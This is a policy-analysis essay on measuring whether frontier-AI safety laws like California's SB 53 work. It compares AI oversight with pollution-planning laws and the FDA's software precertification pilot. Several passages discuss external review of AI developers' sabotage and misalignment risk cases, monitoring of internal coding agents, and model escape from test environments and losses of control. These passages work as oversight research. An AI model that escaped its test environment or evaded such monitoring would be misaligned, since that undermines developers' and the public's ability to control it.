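The delay falls from five months to zero, and SB 53 took effect between the first release and the second. The drop may not be due to the law, because the row compares three kinds of document. Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later place on itself. Anthropic published a system card with each of the three models at launch, so the delay for system cards was zero throughout.

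What METR assessed also changed. For the two Opus models, it reviewed Anthropic's written case that the risk of sabotage was low. For Mythos 5.1, it made what it calls a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research, based mainly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator who coded "outside assessment before release" as yes or no would record an improvement between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1, although the later assessment addressed a different risk and was in some ways lighter.

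The number of days spent testing a model does not show whether the tests can measure its abilities. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR had a limited window in March 2026 to test an early version of another model, Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's tests were reaching the limit of what they could measure, so more days of testing would not necessarily have told it more.

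The record also lacks the date on which Anthropic's own staff began using each model, which the company does not routinely publish. If employees had used Mythos 5.1 for two months before September, a safety report on launch day would have been on time for customers but two months late for risks inside the company. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the day a model became available to most employees as among the most useful dates in METR's later investigation of the company.

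### Counting safety staff and their computing power

A company's safety staff should be easier to count than its precautions, but hardly any company gives a number. The Future of Life Institute asked each company to describe its technical safety research teams and estimate their full-time technical staff, counting each person once. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, Anthropic linked to the pages of several teams, and Meta named two teams. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. The institute had asked companies to distinguish such work from longer-term research. An evaluator who ranked companies on disclosed headcount would put Z.ai first, although it is the only one of the five companies that had commissioned no outside tests.

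Even a complete count of safety researchers would need to be compared with the total number of employees. A company that goes from 60 safety researchers among 600 employees to 90 among 1,500 has raised the number by half but cut the share from 10% to 6%. Headcount will also become a less useful measure as AI does more of the work. OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects and uses a frontier-class model to monitor its internal coding agents. The share of computing power used for safety may then be a better measure than the number of people, but companies treat it as confidential.

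OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how hard it is to check a promise about computing power. In July 2023 the company announced the team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Because the pledge was based on a fixed amount, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that much, but outsiders had no figures to check this against.

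### Dissolved teams and resignations

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that month, after Sutskever and Leike left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply across its research. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, and moved its members to other teams.

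If most members stay, a reorganization like this barely changes the headcount, but the company loses a leader with a budget and direct access to top management, and a group that can object collectively. Counting teams instead can overstate the loss, because a company can close a team and do the same work elsewhere. An evaluator should therefore separately record whom the most senior safety employee reports to and whether that person takes part in release decisions. OpenAI named its safety leaders in its survey answer but did not make either point clear.

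A count of departures would include two resignations from autumn 2026 but omit the reasons for them. *AISN #81* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was one of two internal reviewers of the pilot risk report, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the company's current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

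Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so an evaluator can check whether the next few reports are later, less detailed or much the same. Coxon's departure is harder to use as evidence. It reflects a serious judgment by someone who had worked inside the company, but it does not show which procedure changed, and Hubinger, who also worked there, stayed.

Departure rates also depend on factors other than safety. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. If more of them leave in 2027, the reason may be Bengio's appeal, a better offer or a worsening culture. The most worried staff may also be the ones who leave, which would make a later staff survey look more reassuring.

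Former staff must also be free to explain why they left. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which would make silence from former Meta staff uninformative. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. If that protection works, complaints could rise even when danger does not, just as incident reports can.

### When the developer itself changes

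Companies last longer than models, but they can also change during a study. The International Business Times UK reports that xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. The models kept their name, but the people who decide on releases may have changed along with the owner.

Under SB 53, such a merger can change a developer's duties without any change in its AI work. The law counts affiliates' revenue, and SpaceX's is far above the threshold, so xAI would now be a large frontier developer even if Grok earned nothing.

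An evaluator has to decide whether to continue xAI's series or close it. One reasonable rule is to continue it while the same safety framework applies and the same people approve releases, and otherwise to start a new one. The evaluator should set the rule before seeing the results, because with so few companies the choice matters a lot. In the comparison of American and Chinese companies' index grades, for example, dropping xAI raises SB 53's apparent benefit from 0.22 to 0.33 points. Reporting the result both ways would be safer still.

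OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba had moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected with the company, to lead its work on making society resilient to AI. His move counts as a departure from OpenAI only if the evaluation excludes the foundation. The measure of OpenAI's safety spending also depends on whether the foundation is included, since it has pledged to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience as a core focus.

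### Risk reports on the whole company

Since 2025, Anthropic and METR have moved from assessing single models towards assessing companies. METR (2025) announced that it would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company "as an entity (as opposed to focusing on a single model)". In early 2026 it tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, looking at AI agents the companies use internally. METR noted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from any exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

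Anthropic's risk reports have broadened too. The pilot report covered Opus 4. The February 2026 report also assessed a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a version of Sonnet 4.5 called Claude Gov. An evaluator who tested only the generally available versions would have missed both.

The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming things it could have kept to itself. One was that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was in how Anthropic operated its safeguards, so testers could have run the same model with its filters on and found nothing wrong.

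The company chooses what to include in disclosures like this. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections of the report under separate arrangements, and the two reviews differed greatly in depth.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing.

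The section on automated research received far more scrutiny. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from mid-August, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the information it received, which included figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

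METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. The public version of Anthropic's report had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that it was plausible the company had exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

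The public wording was defensible on the number but left out how close the decision was. An evaluator coding public risk reports would have recorded that the threshold was not reached. Only someone who could compare the two versions would have known how uncertain Anthropic was.

The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after the date the report covered. By then Anthropic had released models under six new names. An earlier review, METR (2026), also came out after a newer model. It assessed the automated-research section of the February report and was published on May 8, three weeks after Opus 4.7 had succeeded Opus 4.6. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding was still partly useful because it concerned how Anthropic argues for safety, and the company used such arguments again in August.

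### How much an invited reviewer can check

METR's access had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), a companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

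In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show this information to evaluators who then publish their reasoning. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

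*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, its people are socially close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties to a client might require an accountant to decline the work.

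Still, METR published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic in May and November, which counts against the idea that it simply approves what it sees. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, because METR can criticize but cannot compel an answer or delay a release, and a company that disliked the criticism could end the arrangement.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal approach based on audits. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed, now works at AVERI, an auditing institute. The 48 authors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, Bengio and Bommasani, though listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Several others work for organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

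One proposal for auditing frontier AI companies would have auditors examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, including its digital systems, computing hardware and governance. It uses the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole company. The proposal defines four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve the third or fourth.

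The proposal also sets the timing of each check by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would periodically examine governance and safety culture in depth, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's settings. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when any of those assumptions was no longer true. An evaluator of AI laws could then see which findings about a company were still valid after it replaced its models.

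### What an auditor can add to the public record

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to staff interviews, governance records and data on how a company divides its computing power. Auditors could then check a pledge like OpenAI's 20%, count safety staff by the same definition across companies, and find out whether anyone objected to a release and what happened next. METR's work shows that unreleased models matter too. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

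Auditors with access still need to use judgment, because relying on interviews alone could badly mislead them even when staff are sincere. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress was about 2 times faster.

The greatest advantage of access for an evaluator who starts late is that company records cover earlier years. METR compared Anthropic's progress in 2026 with a period that began in March 2024, long before the investigation started. An auditor could similarly use payroll and computing logs from 2025 to reconstruct safety staffing and resources before SB 53 took effect. The public record lacks this baseline because companies did not publish the figures at the time. But SB 53 does not require outside audits,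 so for now an evaluator would need each company's permission, and companies with less to hide may be more likely to agree.

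## Pollution planning laws and the FDA's software pilot as tests of judging the firm

An auditor with good access could establish that a developer tests its models for longer than it used to, or employs more safety staff, but that would not show whether fewer people come to harm. Regulators of factories and medical software faced the same problem earlier. In the 1990s, fourteen US states required factories to plan how to cut their toxic chemicals but did not dictate the result. The economist Lori Bennear later compared those factories with others to estimate how much a duty to plan reduces pollution. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried appraising software developers so that it could review their products more lightly, but the pilot produced no comparable estimate of the effect on patients.

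### What management-based regulation requires

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule targets operations, for example by requiring a particular filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation targets planning. The firm must study its own hazards and plan how to control them, but it chooses the measures.

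US meat and poultry plants have worked under such a rule since the late 1990s. Each plant must identify the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set a limit for each one, monitor them and correct any breach. Inspectors used to check carcasses mainly by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back.

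Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to suit problems where the government cannot cheaply measure the harm and where firms differ so much, or change so fast, that no single technique fits all of them. Frontier AI meets both conditions. SB 53 largely takes this approach, since each large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it.

Lawmakers can require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 required only planning. A state-authorized planner had to certify each plan, but the factory did not have to follow it, and the public could not read it. A duty to plan can still work if planning uncovers savings. A plant that wastes less solvent also buys less, but its managers may never have looked for the waste because the search costs money and might find nothing. Once the law makes them search, they have a financial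 reason to act on what they find. AI developers will probably find fewer such savings, because isolating a test environment properly mostly adds expense and delay. California's duty to follow the framework therefore matters more than the equivalent duty would have in Massachusetts.

The wording of the duty also affects enforcement. Massachusetts asked for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, which an inspector can hardly enforce. A federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight topics that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including first startup and emergency shutdown. Detailed duties are easier for inspectors to enforce and for evaluators to code, but they remove some of the flexibility that justified the approach.

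Inspectors also depend heavily on what firms write down. The FDA, which applies similar rules to fish processors, could visit each one only once a year. In about half the visits, the product line under inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The law relies on firms knowing their own risks better than inspectors do, but that knowledge also helps firms hide those risks. Coglianese and Lazer add that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, particularly if it is expensive to fix.

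Management-based laws are hard to evaluate because governments have the most reason to choose them where harm is hard to measure. The pollution laws are an exception, because factories were already reporting their releases for another reason.

### Bennear's comparison of 31,000 factories

Since the late 1980s, large US manufacturing plants have had to report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. The reports go into a public federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The requirement applied in states with and without planning laws, so the inventory provided the same outcome measure for both groups of plants.

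Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these reports for just over 31,000 plants to compare changes in the fourteen states that had planning laws, including Massachusetts, with changes elsewhere. She examined the total pounds released, the number of chemicals reported, and whether plants engaged in source reduction, which means changing production to create less waste.

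The main threat to such a comparison is that states with planning laws may differ from other states in other ways. Their residents may care more about pollution, for example, and put pressure on factories with or without a law. Stavins and Miller write in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the research grant behind the study, that the analysis controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, plant and firm characteristics, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. Such controls can only remove measured differences, so unmeasured ones could still bias the comparison.

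Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases by 30% more than other plants did, and they were more likely to engage in source reduction. Releases fell in both groups. Nationally, reported releases of over 300 chemicals fell by more than 45% from the start of the inventory, so a before-and-after study of the fourteen states would have attributed much of this national decline to the laws.

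Massachusetts reported that its toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and that its planning law was at least partly responsible. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable law also beat the national average, so it is hard to tell how much the law contributed. Their figures on chemical accidents are also hard to attribute to planning rules. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first federal planning rule for accidents came only in 1992.

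The effective sample was somewhat smaller than the number of plants, because legislators adopt a law for a whole state and plants in one state are therefore clustered, much like models from one developer. But an evaluator who counted only states would still have had fourteen with the law and thirty-six without. There are about 938 billion ways to choose fourteen states from fifty, compared with 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Chance could still produce a difference between the groups, but the number of states would not prevent a test from detecting a real one.

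A single figure of 30% cannot show whether the effect lasted. A factory might make all the cheap improvements under its first plan and have little left to improve by its third. An evaluator with annual data can check this by estimating the effect separately for each year after a law begins. Similarly, an AI developer might make real changes when it writes its first framework but none after its yearly reviews.

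### The weaknesses of self-reported releases

Factories reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a threshold amount. A plant whose use of a chemical fell just below the threshold could stop reporting it while still releasing it. Most analysts then treated the missing figure as zero.

Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the reporting threshold. If the missing figure is zero, the plant's total releases have fallen by about half, from 1,000 pounds to 495. If the plant still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, the total is 995 pounds, almost unchanged. If releases of the second chemical fell by 5%, the average rate for all plants, the total is 970 pounds.

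To find out how much this matters, the researchers used data from Massachusetts, which collected more information than the federal government, including how much of each chemical a plant used. When a plant stopped reporting a chemical, the state asked why on its form, and about a third of these plants answered. Among those that answered, plants whose use had been close to the threshold were especially likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical. The researchers used this pattern to predict why the other plants had stopped reporting.

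They concluded that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts might be due to the thresholds. The thresholds also distorted comparisons between plants. When the researchers sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds could put a plant in the wrong group 45% of the time.

This problem affects Bennear's 30% figure less than it affects the Massachusetts trend, because the federal thresholds applied in every state. The thresholds would still bias her comparison if planning laws pushed more plants below them, which is plausible because the laws encourage plants to use less of a chemical. Using less is a real improvement, but a smaller one than the recorded fall to zero. The number of chemicals reported is a useful third outcome because it would help researchers detect this bias, although Bennear highlights the effects on pounds and source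 reduction.

A law can also change how honestly plants report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Regulators have fewer ways to check an AI developer's incident reports than to check what a plant releases.

Finally, pounds of chemicals are also only a surrogate for the harm that people worry about, though a much closer one than the existence of a plan. The Massachusetts law grew out of public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on toxic contamination. Counting pounds treats every chemical alike, so a plant that replaced a large amount of a mild chemical with a small amount of a very poisonous one would appear to have improved.

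### A later study with a smaller effect

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader set of state programs, including technical help, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated the programs' effects from differences in when states adopted them. On average, the programs reduced a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15%.

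The smaller figure doesn't contradict Bennear's, because many of these programs only offered help or information. It supports her general finding that governments can reduce pollution without ordering factories to pollute less. But the effect seems to depend on what else regulators do. Technical help reduced releases only of chemicals that other regulations didn't cover. Fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. If the same holds for AI, a duty to plan will have the least effect on activities that are hardest for outsiders to see, such as a company's internal use of its models.

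Bui and Kapon also found that programs in one state reduced releases at plants elsewhere in the same industry, because information spread between plants. Such spillovers benefit the public, but they also improve the comparison group, which makes a program look less effective than it is. Frontier AI is a far smaller industry, and its developers read one another's frameworks and system cards. A company outside California's law could easily copy a practice that the law had prompted at a competitor.

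Following the same plants for sixteen years also has a drawback, because it leaves out plants that opened or closed. Stavins and Miller describe how a cleaner technology spread in chlorine manufacturing mostly because new plants used it and old plants shut down. Existing plants that converted accounted for only a small part of the change. Regulation contributed by reducing demand for chlorine, which hastened the closures. A study of surviving plants would have missed most of the improvement. A study that followed only the AI models on sale both before and after a law would have the same flaw, whereas one that followed developers would include the new models.

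More data does not guarantee agreement, either. Bui and Kapon cite four studies of a federal program that invited companies to cut seventeen priority chemicals voluntarily, and only two of the studies found a significant effect. One possible reason is an error in the inventory, which marked only two of the seventeen chemicals as regulated under the Clean Air Act when all of them were. Researchers who relied on those labels could have credited the voluntary program with reductions that the Act required.

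### The FDA's appraisal of software developers

The FDA's pilot came closer to judging the firm than the planning laws did. Medical software developers update their products often, but the agency's rules date from 1976 and assume that devices change slowly. The FDA launched the Software Precertification pilot in 2017 to see whether trust in a developer could replace part of each product's review. As FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines, the agency would appraise the company, decide whether a given product still needed review before sale, streamline that review if so, and then monitor how the product performed in real use.

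The appraisal rested on five "excellence principles", which FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report, links to particular questions about a company:

- *Product quality*: how it measures quality, deals with defects and handles downtime and patches.
- *Patient safety*: whether it follows its risk-management processes and protects patients' data.
- *Clinical responsibility*: what role its clinical staff play and how information passes between data, testing, reports and linked devices.
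- *Cybersecurity responsibility*: how it finds threats, communicates them and develops countermeasures.
- *Proactive culture*: whether it goes beyond basic staff training and analyzes data on quality.

Nine companies took part voluntarily. The agency stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more respondents identical questions. The agency's appraisers met engineers, clinicians, customer-service staff and others, in person and online.

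These companies and the agency's other sources together used more than 250 overlapping performance measures, such as defects per thousand lines of code or complaints per unit sold. The agency sorted the common ones into nine categories, but companies defined and calculated similar measures differently, which made them hard to combine. An auditor comparing safety staff or testing time across AI developers would likely face the same difficulty.

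In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from data on how well a company's processes worked over time than from its written procedures alone. Some companies could show that they followed a procedure, while more mature ones could also point to a case where their data had led them to change a process or product. An AI auditor could ask for the same kind of evidence, such as a test result that delayed a release, in addition to a developer's published framework.

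### Testing the appraisals against ordinary review

The FDA first ran retrospective tests. Staff took applications they had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual software development documents with a summary of the company's appraisal, to see whether the new package would have been enough to judge the product safe and effective.

Brief summaries were the worst format because they left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal. The agency concluded that reviewers needed either a plain statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further checks, or a detailed report that they could examine with the product in mind. Its account of these tests does not report how often the lighter review and the ordinary one would have reached the same decision, which is the figure an evaluator would most want.

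The agency then ran prospective tests on new applications. It put each product through ordinary review and compared the result with a mock package based on the appraisal. The mock package had no influence on the decision, so the test put no patients at risk. But the agency could formally use only one legal route, meant for new types of device, and the nine pilot companies had few products that qualified. Approving a product by this route also creates rules for similar later devices, including those from companies outside the pilot.

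McCarty (2022), in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, writes that no legal barrier separated the pilot from everyone else's applications. The pilot was therefore too small to learn much from, and its effects could not be confined to the participants.

### Why the pilot ended

In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the program was not practical under its existing legal powers. It could not require companies to supply the extra information, and although the nine companies in the pilot volunteered a lot of it, the agency struggled to build consistent methods from it. The agency had also chosen not to fix the appraisal criteria in advance, to avoid restricting the design too early. As a result, the findings were less specific than regulatory decisions require.

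Critics had anticipated the legal problem. Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022) reports that three US senators questioned the agency's authority in 2018 and asked whether the program would improperly reduce the fees companies pay for reviews. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that an expert who had warned about the agency's authority early on felt vindicated. The agency conceded the point and asked Congress for new powers, which it said could supplement rather than replace the existing routes to market. Meanwhile, it would develop better tools under existing law.

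Jones (2022) criticized the report's substance in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a mailing-list post whose title misnames the agency, calling the report "free of any 'key findings'" despite its subtitle. That is too harsh, because the report does include findings about the uses and limits of appraising a company. Information about how a company develops software can apply to many of its products. But the agency found that such appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that it was not yet ready to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

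Jones's complaint is fairer if the key question is whether well-run companies make safer products. The FDA assumed they do, writing that rigorous and consistent processes result in safe and effective software. Its report does not compare appraisal results with patient injuries or any other health outcome. In a 2020 update, the FDA had already acknowledged that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might appear in data from real use.

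New legal powers would not have been enough to test the premise, because a test requires comparing well-run companies with badly run ones. The program was meant for companies with a strong culture of quality, and its nine volunteers were unlikely to include many badly run ones.

### When better practices do not mean less harm

A measure can stand in for an outcome only if changing the measure also changes the outcome. The surrogate problem is that this link may be weak or absent, and can look strong in the data even when it is absent.

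Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, cite a study of British factories that had adopted environmental management systems, which are formal arrangements for setting environmental goals, training staff and checking progress. These factories kept better records and trained their workers better than similar factories without such systems, but they had no fewer accidents, and regulators took enforcement action against them just as often. A scorecard based on records and training would have ranked them higher even though they did no better on accidents or enforcement.

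Most of the studies Coglianese and Nash review are more encouraging. Electronics plants with management systems released somewhat less toxic pollution, and US plants certified to an international standard reduced harmful air emissions more than uncertified plants did. Some of the positive results are weaker evidence because they rely on managers' own reports. Overall, the evidence suggests that good management often helps, but not reliably enough for an evaluator to assume it will help in a new industry.

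American food plants show the opposite pattern. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations of the planning rules at 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet Salmonella in meat fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes, and the department had introduced limits on Salmonella alongside the planning rules. Still, an evaluator who judged the program only by the quality of the plans would have called it a failure even though Salmonella was falling.

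Cases are hardest to interpret when practice and outcome improve together. Coglianese and Nash describe Louisiana Pacific, a wood-products company that introduced a management system after the Environmental Protection Agency sued it over illegal air emissions. One of its plants then found a way to recycle wood chips. The system may have led to this improvement, or the lawsuit may have made managers more committed to the environment, and that commitment led to both the system and the recycling. If commitment caused the improvement, a law that forces uncommitted companies to adopt such a system will achieve little.

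A made-up example shows how misleading the data can be. Suppose 5 of 100 committed companies have an accident each year, compared with 15 of 100 uncommitted ones. Suppose also that a safety practice has no effect, but 80 of the committed companies follow it and only 20 of the uncommitted ones do.

Accident rate with the practice: (80 × 5% + 20 × 15%) / 100 = 7%

Accident rate without it: (20 × 5% + 80 × 15%) / 100 = 13%

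The practice appears to cut accidents by almost half, but if a law makes all 200 companies adopt it, the overall accident rate will stay at 10%.

To avoid this trap, an evaluator has to measure both the practice and the outcome, and see what happens to each when something outside the company's control changes the practice. For small changes, the relationship is roughly

effect of the law on harm = (change in the practice × effect of the practice on harm) + effects by other routes.

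A study of practices alone estimates only the first quantity on the right. Bennear's study is valuable because it measured a practice (source reduction) and an outcome (pounds released) at the same plants, and the laws improved both. It doesn't prove that source reduction caused the whole fall in releases, since the laws may also have worked in other ways, such as by making managers nervous about future regulation. That uncertainty matters little for judging those laws, because releases fell, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure only source reduction next time and infer the effect on releases.

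The effect of a practice can also change once a law rewards it. A company that hires outside testers voluntarily probably wants to know what they find, but one that is required to hire them may choose the cheapest testers and the narrowest questions. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may "simply go through the motions" when they have no incentive to use planning for the public's benefit. Data from voluntary testing could therefore overstate how much compulsory testing will improve safety.

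### Firms, outcomes and time in frontier AI

The table compares the two earlier regimes with the current AI laws on the features that decided whether researchers could learn from them.

| | State planning laws | FDA pilot | Frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | Just over 31,000 plants in Bennear's study | 9 companies | About 12 companies with published frameworks |
| Comparison | Plants in states without such a law | Ordinary review of the same products | Few companies outside the laws, most of them quite different |
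| Outcome | Pounds of chemicals released | No patient outcomes in the final report | Incidents, under differing definitions and mostly in confidential reports |
| Time | Annual data, 16 years of it in Bui and Kapon's study | Just over 5 years | SB 53 in force for 11 months |

Frontier AI has about as few companies as the FDA pilot had, and so far its outcome data is little better. Neither problem will ease with time unless someone records the same outcome for every developer each year. The toxic inventory was most useful because it included plants that no planning law applied to and began before most of those laws did. SB 53's incident reports cover only developers subject to the law and began when it did, so they provide neither a comparison group nor a baseline.

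Bennear's 30% should not be applied to AI either. Stavins and Miller's theoretical model implies that planning laws work best where more risk-management effort reliably reduces risk. Chemical engineers who look for waste can usually find some and measure the saving, but AI developers know much less about which precautions prevent a model from escaping its test environment or helping someone build a weapon.

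Suppose, though, that an AI law did reduce serious incidents by 30%, and that half of all frontier AI work fell under the law and half did not. If the two halves had *a* and *b* incidents, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio would be about

√(1/a + 1/b).

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% level, the logarithm of the ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.36, so the standard error must be at most about 0.13, which requires roughly 250 incidents in total. That is about three times the 80 or so losses of control that California's complaint attributes to OpenAI. The calculation also assumes that every company reports all its incidents and that the incidents are independent. If incidents cluster because they share a cause, the evaluator would need many more than 250.

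## Capability tiers as the unit of comparison

Bennear could compare factories in different states because they all reported the pounds of chemicals they released. AI developers report no such uniform measure, but many of them rate how dangerous their models' abilities are, and a high enough rating triggers extra safeguards. An evaluator could use these capability tiers to hold the level of danger roughly constant and ask whether developers whose models reached it after a law took more care than those whose models reached it before.

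### How the tiers work

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it catalogued in December 2025, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The table compares three developers' tiers for chemical and biological weapons, though Google DeepMind's tiers also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. It draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), METR's extracts from OpenAI's framework, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI.

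| Developer | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon |
| OpenAI | *High*: the model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | *Critical*: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering or synthesis itself |
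| Google DeepMind | *Tracked*: the model could enable groups with low to medium resources to pose a material risk of significant harm | *Critical*: the same, but for severe harm |

Tiers with the same name don't always match. A model that helped people with little skill build a known weapon would be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI. Some tiers have no counterpart elsewhere, such as OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity, which Anthropic's policy lacks. One of Anthropic's tiers depends partly on how a model is used, because it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore be in that tier at a company that lets it help train its successors, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers.

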